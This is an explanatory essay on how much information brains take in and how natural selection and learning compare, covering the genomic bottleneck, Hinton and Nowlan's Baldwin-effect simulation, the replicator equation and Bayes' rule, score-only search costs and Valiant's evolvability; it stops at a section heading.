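A brain can learn only from the information it takes in, however it changes its synapses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people process about 10 bits of information per second when they act.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. The count covers only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds no bits.

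Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so that is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give these rates for other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
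| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, so 10 bits per second is a rough figure. It is still far below the 1.6 billion or so bits per second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

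At 16 waking hours a day, 10 bits per second comes to 4.2 billion bits in twenty years, or about half a gigabyte, but most of it passes through without leaving a lasting trace. A typist who copies documents for an hour handles 36,000 bits and may remember hardly any of them. In one minute the typist handles 600 bits, as many as humans could gain in a generation under the most generous limit on natural selection, but the bits gained through selection stay in the genome.

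People also retain only part of the language they take in. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites estimates that a person has taken in 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, that is at most 2 billion bits. Nobody could recite all those words, but a person retains a vocabulary of about 42,000 words, the grammar, and some of what people said. Building that vocabulary takes an average of about six new words a day.

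Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's storage capacity at roughly 50 terabytes by multiplying 100 trillion synapses by about 5 bits each. They think people use very little of it, because even someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

This ceiling holds only if no information enters the brain by another route. Zheng and Meister consider kittens that grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, and learning that range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation works for a simple fact about the whole visual scene but reveals little about learning to tell hundreds of faces apart.

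Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the figure in a 2025 comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". If unconscious control also leaves lasting changes, a child learning to walk could be storing information much faster than 10 bits per second.

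## What does evolution supply to a brain, and what is left to learning?

A child takes about a year to learn to walk, but a foal walks within hours of birth. The foal has had almost no time to practise, so most of the wiring that controls its legs must come from its genes. The child also inherits a great deal, including mechanisms for learning that evolved by natural selection, such as the receptors that strengthen its synapses and the dopamine neurons that respond to rewards.

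Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes learning as an inner loop nested within the outer loop of natural selection. An animal that learns well tends to leave more offspring, so learning affects which genes spread.

### Too many connections to list

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to an old compact disc.

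Zador estimated how much information it would take to list the brain's connections, leaving out their strengths. Specifying which of about 100 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 100 trillion synapses, that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

A small enough animal doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has 302² = 91,204 entries, far fewer than the about 200 million bits its genome can hold. Worms from the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

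In larger brains, genes have to supply rules instead. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size. Other rules work through molecules on cell surfaces, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. *Neuroscience needs evolution* (Cisek and Hayden, 2022) compares the genome to a recipe rather than a blueprint. Later steps in a recipe depend on earlier ones, so the early steps are hard to change. In the eyes of vertebrates, for example, the light-sensitive cells face away from the light. This arrangement arose when the nervous system of a distant ancestor folded inward, and selection couldn't turn the cells round without disrupting later steps.

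Zador calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck" and argues that it may be an advantage, because short rules are more likely to work in new situations. He infers from the same arithmetic that the genome must contain compressed instructions for much innate behaviour, while *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ from person to person. Both can be right, because a short rule can produce some enormous circuits but not others. Genes can determine which kinds of cell connect and roughly where, and leave the individual synapses to chance and experience.

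### Why some behaviour is innate

Zador's best evidence for innate behaviour comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig very different burrows, some with longer and more complex tunnels than others. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

Selection would favour abilities that are present at birth. Suppose the young of one species perform at 98% of adult ability from birth, while those of a rival species start at 50% and need a month to learn the rest. If both end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month.

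Learning is worth the delay when it eventually leads to better performance, which often happens when conditions change faster than genes can evolve. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees in its own valley are. Many abilities combine inheritance and learning. Young rats form place cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make a map is innate, but the map itself depends on the surroundings.

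### A simulated genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper that Zador co-wrote, tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works from the start. Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. Much smaller networks, with 1,973 numbers between them, played the part of the genome. Each neuron had a label of ten 1s and 0s, loosely like the molecules on a cell's surface. The genome took the labels of two neurons and gave the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then repeated three steps 500 times:

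1. Train the main network briefly.
2. Adjust the genome so that it approximately reproduces the trained connections.
3. Build a new main network from the genome.

The final genome produced a network that identified 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and 98% for a fully trained network. A genome of only 613 numbers produced a network that identified 79%. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built in a similar way performed better than directly trained ones as tasks became more complex.

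Compression sometimes improved the behaviour itself. Shuvaev and colleagues rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward fast. With an ordinary network, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, but with a network built from a genome, it ran normally. The networks built from a genome also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

The better start didn't make the networks learn faster, however. On a harder set of images, they began at 76% instead of 10%, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. Step 2 is also impossible in animals, because it copies what a network has learned into its genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired. The experiment shows that a small genome can encode a capable network, but not that natural selection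 could find that genome.

### How learning can guide natural selection

Learning can influence genes without learned skills being copied into them. James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that if a useful skill takes time to learn, individuals born with part of it will learn the rest sooner and leave more offspring. Through this process, called the Baldwin effect, genes may come to supply more of the skill over many generations.

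Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea with a genetic algorithm. They imagined a brain with 20 possible connections that is useful only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection and has three variants: 1 makes the connection right, 0 makes it wrong, and ? leaves it to learning. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the settings. There are 1,000 individuals, and at the start each gene has a 25% chance of being 1, 25% of being 0 and 50% of being ?. Each individual gets up to 1,000 trials, in which it sets all its ?s at random, and it stops if every connection is right. Its fitness is

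F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of trials it used. An individual born with everything right has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Offspring inherit the ?s, not the settings that their parents found.

Without learning, there are about a million possible genomes and all but one have the same fitness. Selection can't favour a genome with 19 correct genes over one with none. With learning, Harvey's calculations give a very different picture for genomes that contain no 0s:

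| Number of ?s (the rest are 1s) | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.0 |

Learning lets selection favor individuals that are close to the solution, when otherwise only an exact match would raise fitness. A single 0 still makes success impossible, and only about 3 of the first 1,000 individuals have none. But once an individual succeeds, its genes spread quickly, and the 0s disappear within about 20 generations. Hinton and Nowlan's populations without learning never solved the problem.

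Selection only weakly favors replacing the last ? with a 1, because doing so raises fitness only from 19.96 to 20. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, puts the share of ?s that remained in the original simulation at about 45%. Harvey usually got between 5% and 20% and couldn't explain the higher figure. Much of what remains is due to chance. Within about ten generations, at least half of all the genes in the population typically come from the first successful individual, including its ?s. If every individual ends up with a ? in the same position, no 1 can replace it, because the simulation has no mutation.

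So the original simulation didn't quite show a learned skill becoming innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that it only showed selection for the ability to learn. They ran the model until every individual was identical. In 16.7% of runs, all 20 genes became fixed as 1s, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated the chance of this without learning at about 1 in 10 million. Learning therefore greatly improved the odds, although most runs still failed. But when learning was very easy, being born with the right connections gave almost no advantage, so fixation became less likely.

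It is unclear how often real evolution faces a spike like this. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that the effect matters little if each step towards an adaptation is useful by itself, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that organs that are useless until complete exist in nature. The model also gives every connection its own gene, which the human genome has no room for. Hinton and Nowlan anticipated this objection, arguing that genes could instead shift the probabilities of many connections at once. Learning would still help selection in that case, but it would be harder for genes to reproduce exactly what an animal had learned. Downing accepts in *Development and the Baldwin Effect* that development may loosen the match between genes and traits so much that the effect doesn't occur in biology.

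### Selecting for the ability to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined a genetic algorithm with gradient descent. In each generation, the program briefly trained every network on a task, then scored them all and chose the best three as parents. Offspring inherited their parents' connection strengths from before training, with small random changes, so learned changes were not passed on. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, regardless of how well they performed before training.

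In the first task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. The genetic algorithm and gradient descent each solved this perfectly when used alone. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks averaged 5.3 steps, no better than the 6.9 of untrained networks. However, the choices between left and right made by the networks from the combined method agreed with those of successful networks more often than chance would predict.

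In the second task, the networks had to learn facts such as "a canary can fly". Even after 4,000 generations of evolution, they did badly before training, but gradient descent then brought them to over 99% accuracy in 148 passes through the data. Networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes.

Achieving that saving took 40 million passes, over 4,000 generations with 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network. Each later learner saves about 1,450 passes, so the method reduces the total only after about 28,000 learners. Natural selection can make up for such a long search because every newborn in the species benefits.

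Shuvaev and colleagues' procedure improved initial performance but not the speed of learning. Midler and Vazquez got the opposite result, probably because their procedure counted only performance after practice, while Shuvaev and colleagues' aimed at performance at birth. If the same applies to animals, selection should give foals finished skills, because predators threaten them from the first day. Human babies have years of protection, so selection should give them a better ability to learn.

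The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews, and the editors called the study useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that each offspring inherits every connection strength, which conflicts with the genomic bottleneck. The reviewer also asked for a comparison to show how much selection contributed, and pointed out that evolution prepares animals for many tasks, not one. The other reviewer noted that Hinton and Nowlan had already prevented learned settings from being inherited, and that very similar algorithms had appeared in 2018 and 2020. This reviewer suspected that the result depends heavily on the settings, since the networks got 100 passes per generation and needed 148 to succeed. The networks may have evolved to represent every item differently, which makes the items easier to tell apart. In that case, the tenfold speed-up may not carry over to other tasks.

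### Specialised parts or a general learner?

Nearly everyone accepts that genes supply some of the brain's structure. People disagree about whether genes build many specialised parts or mainly a general learning system with inherited drives such as hunger and curiosity.

The evidence for specialised parts is partly their age. Cisek and Hayden cite work showing that lampreys and mammals share a basic brain plan, including circuits for steering, approach and escape, although their lineages separated about half a billion years ago. Zador adds that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, and that damage to one area of the human cortex permanently impairs face recognition.

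The damage does not by itself show that the area evolved for its function, because an area can also become specialised through learning. A stroke can take away the ability to read while leaving speech intact, and writing is too recent for people to have evolved a brain area for reading. The monkeys' preference is harder to explain by learning.

Anderson and Finlay (2014), in *Allocating structure to function*, argue against the idea that genes specify a separate module for each function. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, the same smell neuron can make the animal approach or avoid the same odour, depending on which other chemicals are present. Across species, the sizes of different brain parts mostly rise and fall together, so only a few percent of the variation is left to match with particular behaviours. But larger overall brain size is associated with more flexible behaviour and more success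 in new habitats. Anderson and Finlay also think that general mechanisms such as Hebbian learning let a brain use a new source of information without natural selection first producing a circuit for it.

This is good evidence against the idea that each neuron has only one job, but not against innate behaviour. The worm's reactions to smells can be innate even if each neuron takes part in several of them.

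A general learner also needs a signal to learn from. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that their simulated animals had to be able to recognise success before learning could help them. In the dopamine model, too, something other than learning has to determine that juice counts as a reward. Inherited drives can do this, and specifying them takes far less information than specifying a finished skill.

The case for specialised inherited behaviour is strong for deer mice and spiders but weaker for language and reasoning, partly because evolution had so little time to shape them. Zador notes that modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old and that nothing in the human brain is known to work on principles absent from a mouse's. About 12,000 human generations fit into 300,000 years, enough for roughly a dozen new variants in a row if each depends on the one before and takes a thousand generations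 to spread. Selection on existing variation could enlarge or adjust old circuits much faster, and language may have begun to evolve earlier. But evolution seems unlikely to have added a large set of complicated new parts, especially as people may also learn some of their ways of thinking from one another.

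## Are natural selection and learning the same process mathematically?

In 2009, two researchers independently pointed out that a standard equation for natural selection has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Others have since written selection and gradient descent as cases of a single equation. The mathematics is sound, but it mostly describes how the shares of existing variants change. It doesn't explain where new variants come from or how much work it takes to find out which ones are good, and selection and learning can differ greatly in both respects.

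### Two types and two hypotheses

The replicator equation gives a type's share of a population after one round of selection:

x′ = x × w / w̄

Here x is the type's share beforehand, w is its fitness and w̄ is the average fitness of the population. If two types start at 50% each, with fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, the average is 1, so the shares become 60% and 40% after one generation. The average is then 1.04, and after another generation the shares are 69% and 31%.

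Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

where P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence E comes in. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is the average likelihood across all the hypotheses. Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both seem equally probable. If the first toss is heads, the probabilities become 60% and 40%. A second heads takes them to 69% and 31%. The likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 are half the fitnesses of 1.2 and 0.8, but only the ratio matters.

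*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) both set out this correspondence. Harper adds that Bayes' rule is narrower than the replicator equation. The likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable its rivals are, but a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. For example, if birds look for the most common colour of moth, a rare colour is safer.

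The match is less impressive than it looks. If someone puts equal sums into two funds, and one gains 20% while the other loses 20%, the funds end up as 60% and 40% of the total, but nobody would say the account has learned anything. Iacovacci (2026) also argues, more generally, in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the replicator equation fits anything whose parts grow in proportion to their size, and that many such things have nothing to do with inference.

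### Genes as players in a game

Computer scientists use a similar formula in a decision-making method called multiplicative weights. Suppose a gambler follows several tipsters and gives each one a weight. After every race, he multiplies each weight by 1 + εg, where g is how well that tipster did and ε sets how fast the weights change. In the long run, this method does almost as well on average as the best single tipster. *Making the most of potential* shows that when ε is very large, the method becomes exactly the replicator equation.

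In an asexual species, parents pass on their whole genomes, so each genome corresponds to a tipster. Sex breaks genomes up, so Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, treated each gene as a separate player in a game where all players get the same payoff. A gene's variants are its possible moves, and each variant's share of the population is the probability that the gene plays it. They showed that when fitness differences are small, the standard equations for selection with sex are identical to the equations for this game when every gene uses multiplicative weights.

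*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) gives an example with two genes. The first has three variants, with shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. Each variant's fitness depends on which variant of the second gene comes with it, and their average fitnesses are 0.70, 1.32 and 1.00. The population's average fitness is 1.005, so the shares become 17%, 33% and 50%, the same shares that the multiplicative weights algorithm would produce.

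Meir and Parkes proved that the match holds for fitness differences of any size, but they found two gaps in the original argument. Chastain and colleagues had assumed that different genes stay statistically independent, which selection itself can prevent. They had also suggested that evolution maximises a mixture of past performance and diversity. Meir and Parkes replied that this would be true wherever the population settled. The match therefore doesn't show that sex leads populations to especially good outcomes. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues hadn't proved that the population settles down or that its fitness always rises as it does.

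### One equation for selection and gradient descent

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait and Δz̄ is the change in its average. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures how much fitness and the trait vary together. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by the parents' fitness.

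Suppose half the wolves in a population have legs of 42 centimetres and a fitness of 1.2, and the other half have legs of 38 centimetres and a fitness of 0.8. The covariance is 0.4, so if cubs have the same leg length as their parents, the average leg length rises from 40 to 40.4 centimetres. If the cubs of long-legged wolves instead have legs a centimetre shorter than their parents' legs, the second term is −0.6 and the average falls to 39.8.

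Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, used this equation to derive a general formula for improvement:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The symbol θ stands for the traits or adjustable numbers that change. The force f is the slope of performance, and M scales the step. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. For the wolves whose cubs resemble them, each extra centimetre of leg adds 0.1 to fitness, so f is 0.1. M is the variance of leg length, 4, so the rise is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 centimetres. Gradient descent multiplies a slope by a step size in the same way. Frank fits Bayesian updating and most of the usual methods for training neural networks into the same formula.

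The comparison shows that variation in a population has the same role as the step size in gradient descent, except that a programmer can choose the step size, while a population is limited to the variation it has.

However, Frank describes the formula as a way of dividing change into parts, which makes it true by definition. Distance equals speed times time for both a snail and a train, but that doesn't mean they move in the same way.

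### Where do new variants come from?

In the replicator equation, a type with a share of 0 stays at 0, because 0 times any fitness is 0. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Both formulas therefore require the possibilities to be listed in advance.

Selection no longer matches Bayes' rule when offspring can mutate. Suppose selection has brought the two types to 60% and 40%, and 1% of the offspring of each type mutate into the other. The shares become 59.8% and 40.2%, whereas Bayes' rule would give 60% and 40% for the same evidence. Iacovacci reports that Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, found a statistical counterpart in methods for tracking something that may change. In the coin example, mutation corresponds to a 1% chance that someone secretly swaps the coin for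 the other one between tosses. This accounts for mutation between types already on the list, but not for mutation into a type that nobody has listed.

The equation also assumes an infinite population. In a real one, even a useful new variant usually disappears by chance, whereas Bayes' rule never discards a good hypothesis by accident. A real population can't contain every possible variant: a stretch of 100 positions with two options each has about 10³⁰ versions, and a population of a million holds at most a million of them. No brain or computer can list 10³⁰ hypotheses one by one either, so practical learners also need a way to generate new candidates.

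Iacovacci proposes comparing evolution to a series of medical trials instead. Each mutation is a treatment, the mutant offspring is the patient, and the parent, which has the same genes except for the mutation, is the control. The change in average fitness then splits into two parts:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + (average effect of new mutations)

In the example with two types, the variance in fitness is 0.04, which accounts for the rise in average fitness from 1 to 1.04. The second part is usually negative, because more mutations do harm than good. Iacovacci works this out only for asexual species in a constant environment. The comparison with a trial fits blind variation well, since a trial also assigns treatments at random. But a trial only tests a treatment and doesn't produce the next one.

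### The cost of having only a score

An infinite population amounts to an unlimited number of trials. Any real search has a limited number, so it matters whether each trial gives a single score or a list of errors, as it did in the toy problem with the string of 1s.

In a system with n adjustable numbers, the gradient is the list of n slopes, one for each number. Backpropagation calculates all of them with about as much computation as a few trials. A search that has only scores can make a small random change to the numbers, measure how much better or worse the system gets, and then move forwards or backwards along that change.

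When there are many numbers to adjust, one random direction captures very little of the gradient. The gradient can be pictured as an arrow. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared length is the sum of the squares of its parts along n perpendicular directions, one for each number. All directions are equally likely, so a random one captures 1/n of the squared length on average. With two numbers and slopes of 3 and 4, the squared length is 25 and a random direction captures 12.5 on average. With a million numbers, the average is a millionth of the total. For small steps of this kind, the improvement is proportional to the squared length captured, so the search needs about n trials to match one gradient step.

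*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) gives the same figure for a standard random search, which is n times slower than gradient descent. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), Duchi, Jordan and colleagues found that comparing pairs of scores multiplies the error remaining after a given number of steps by at most √n. The two results agree because the error in Duchi and colleagues' setting falls with the square root of the number of steps, so offsetting a √n-fold increase in error takes n times as many steps.

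In general, a cleverer search can't avoid these extra trials. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, studied bowl-shaped problems, which have no false bottoms to get stuck in. The search could choose its trials in any way, and its scores were perfectly accurate. On the hardest of these problems, it still needs about n times as many trials as a gradient method needs steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. This result holds if the required accuracy isn't too high for the size of the problem.

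### Why the cost can be much smaller

A random change usually moves the system sideways, in directions that have little to do with the gradient. The search has to take tiny steps if these sideways moves make things worse, but it can take much larger ones if they make no difference, which is why many problems are easier than the worst case.

As a simple case, suppose that the error curves upward equally in r directions and is flat in all the others. The search draws a random change in which every number varies by about 1. It then moves along that change by η times the measured slope. In units of the gradient's squared length, the average improvement is

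η − η²(r + 2)/2

The first part is the progress along the gradient and the second is the loss from curvature. The best choice is η = 1/(r + 2), which gives an improvement of 1/(2(r + 2)), while the best gradient step gives 1/2. The search therefore needs about r + 2 trials to match one gradient step, regardless of n. With a billion adjustable numbers and 200 curved directions, that is about 202 trials instead of a billion.

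Real problems don't divide neatly into curved and flat directions, so researchers use an effective number of dimensions. One version is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest. *DPZero* (2023) gives an example where the second-largest curvature is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on. No direction is completely flat, but with a billion adjustable numbers, the effective number of dimensions is only about 21. Language models seem to have a similar property. *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that 200 dimensions or fewer can be enough for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). This helps explain how Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, improved a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers using only 30 random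 changes per step.

So the full factor of n applies only to the hard cases. For other problems the factor is smaller, by an amount that depends on the problem's shape. Natural selection also runs many trials at once. A population of a million produces a million results per generation, although each is only a noisy count of offspring.

### What can evolve in a reasonable time?

The disadvantage of having only a score can be far greater than a factor of n. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities selection can produce without an implausible amount of luck.

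Cells have to respond to combinations of conditions. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, makes large amounts of its enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. In Valiant's model, n conditions can each be on or off, and an ideal rule f gives the best response to every combination. The organism has its own rule, r. It gains a point whenever r gives the same response as f and loses a point whenever it doesn't. Its performance is the average over all the combinations it may meet:

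Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here x is a combination of conditions and D(x) is how often it occurs. Both rules give +1 for "on" and −1 for "off", so a perfect rule scores 1 and one that is right half the time scores 0.

Evolution then goes through the following steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule.
2. Each variant meets a limited sample of conditions and gets a total score.
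3. If any variants are clearly better than the current rule, one of them replaces it.
4. Otherwise, one of the rules that are about as good as the current one takes its place, which may be the current rule itself.

Natural selection acts only on the total effect of an organism's responses. Suppose two bacteria each respond wrongly ten times, one mostly when it is cold and the other mostly when it is hot. If the mistakes are equally harmful, both leave the same number of offspring. A learner that observes individual examples could detect the difference and correct the response to cold or to heat.

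Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class, from any starting point, using resources that grow no faster than a power of n, the number of conditions. This limit matters because, for 100 conditions, n² is 10,000 while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

### Three bits

Conjunctions and parities are two kinds of rule that show the difference. A conjunction responds only if all the conditions on its list are on, and a parity responds only if an odd number of them are. With three conditions, or bits, there are eight possible inputs. Suppose the right list is bits 1 and 2, and all eight inputs are equally common (a "uniform distribution"). The table gives the number of inputs on which each possible list produces the right response.

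| Bits on the list | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the conjunction, every wrong list has a neighbour that scores higher. Evolution may start with the empty list, which means always responding and scores 2. Adding bit 3 is a mistake, but it still raises the score to 4. Adding bit 1 and then bit 2 raises it to 6 and then 7, and dropping bit 3 raises it to 8. Valiant proved that this works for any number of conditions, with mutations that add, drop or swap one condition at a time. The number of generations needed grows only slightly faster than n. The proof covers conjunctions without "not", and rules with "not" also work if evolution can start from the empty list.

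For the parity, every wrong list scores 4 of 8. Suppose the organism's list is bits 1 and 3. Bit 1 is in both lists, so it affects both responses equally. The two rules therefore disagree when exactly one of bits 2 and 3 is on, which happens for half of the inputs. The same is true of any two different lists, because flipping a bit that is in only one of them always switches the rules between agreeing and disagreeing. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ lists, and since all the wrong ones have the same fitness, their scores don't help identify the right one.

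A learner that gets single examples can solve the problem with simple algebra. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 for bits on the right list and 0 for the others, and count only whether sums are odd or even:

- Only bit 1 is on and the right response is "on", so a₁ is odd, which means a₁ = 1.
- Bits 1 and 2 are on and the right response is "off", so a₁ + a₂ is even and a₂ = 1.
- Bits 2 and 3 are on and the right response is "on", so a₂ + a₃ is odd and a₃ = 0.

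Three well-chosen examples are enough for three bits. For 100 bits, a few more than 100 random examples will usually do.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated Valiant's process with 5 to 50 bits and 1,000 sampled inputs per generation. Conjunctions without "not" evolved, but parities didn't. Changes that didn't affect the score were important because they let the process move off flat stretches. Performance dropped sharply on some problems of intermediate size, such as 10 bits. Valiant's guarantee assumes far larger samples, which grow as (n/ε)⁶, where n is the number of bits and ε is the permitted error. For 10 bits and an error of 0.1, that is a trillion inputs, ignoring constant factors. A function can therefore be evolvable in Valiant's sense but still impractical for a real species to evolve.

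### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Valiant proved that anything evolvable in this sense is also learnable from examples. Parities are learnable but not evolvable, so evolution is strictly weaker than learning. Valiant therefore regards evolution as a form of learning, with an organism's abilities consisting of what its ancestors learned over billions of years plus what it has learned in its own life. His claim is more interesting than the match with Bayes' rule because it makes predictions about what evolution can't do.

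In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that the rules that can evolve in Valiant's model are exactly those that a learner can find with a reasonable number of correlational statistical queries. A learner that uses statistical queries never receives single examples, only averages, such as how often bit 3 is on when the right response is "on". A correlational query is more limited, because it gives only an estimate of how well a proposed rule agrees with the right one.

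Feldman also showed that correlational queries are as powerful as the wider kind when the distribution of conditions is fixed and known. Many more classes of rule, including conjunctions with "not", are therefore evolvable under the uniform distribution. But in 2011 Feldman proved that no single evolutionary process of this kind can find conjunctions under every possible distribution, so even the easy case in the table depends on the mix of conditions that organisms meet.

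Valiant doesn't think the failure with parities rules out most complex adaptations. Parities over many conditions look biologically unnatural, as the theory would predict. Evolution can also build complicated rules in stages, with the products of one stage serving as conditions for the next. A parity of 100 bits could evolve if the parity of the first two bits were useful, then the parity of the first three, and so on. Each stage must be useful, as must each step in Yudkowsky's chains of variants that depend on one another.

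### Does parity separate evolution from brains?

The learner that solved the parity problem used algebra, but neural networks don't normally learn that way. Gradient descent usually averages its slopes over many examples, which loses much of the detail that the algebra needs. In the three-bit problem, bit 1 alone doesn't predict the right response, because when it is on, the response should be "on" for two inputs and "off" for the other two. The same is true of the other bits, so in a network that has no intermediate layers and starts with all its weights at zero, the average slope for each bit's connection is 0.

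Networks with extra layers can combine bits, and they do learn parities of a few bits. For parities of many bits, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the average slopes are almost the same whichever bits determine the parity, so the slopes contain almost no information about which bits matter. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can learn parities if it uses one example at a time, but their proof relies on a specially designed network.

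People don't find long parities by practice either. Someone who knows algebra can solve the problem on paper, but that method comes from culture, and a single wrong response among the examples can spoil the whole solution. Parity therefore proves that some learners can do what selection in Valiant's model can't, but not that brains can, whichever learning rule they use. The factor of n is better evidence that a brain with detailed error signals has an advantage, although that advantage also shrinks on problems with few effective dimensions.

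Valiant's model may also underestimate evolution, because it follows one rule at a time and leaves out sexual recombination. In 2011, Varun Kanade added recombination and proved that it can exponentially reduce the number of generations needed to evolve conjunctions under some distributions, compared with earlier results. This requires larger populations. Evolution with recombination still uses only total scores, so adding it doesn't make parities evolvable.

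Artem Kaznatcheev proved in 2020 that interactions between organisms can let a population reach the right parity in a number of generations that grows only as a power of n. In Kaznatcheev's model, the mix of types in the population affects which conditions each individual meets. A type's fitness therefore depends on how common the other types are, and not only on its average success over a fixed set of conditions. This same dependence makes the replicator equation more general than Bayes' rule. Organisms often do change the conditions that others face, for example by competing for food or spreading disease, but the proof requires these effects to take a particular form.

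## Is human thinking a kind of evolution?

The equations for selection start from a list of variants and don't explain how new ones arise. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that new ideas come from guessing, and that thinking is itself a kind of evolution because people keep the guesses that survive testing. Their critics agree that people guess and are often wrong, but doubt that the guesses are blind the way mutations are.

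The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* points out that whether the brain evolved and whether thinking is itself a kind of evolution are separate questions. Natural selection could have produced a brain that doesn't work by selection.

### The case for yes

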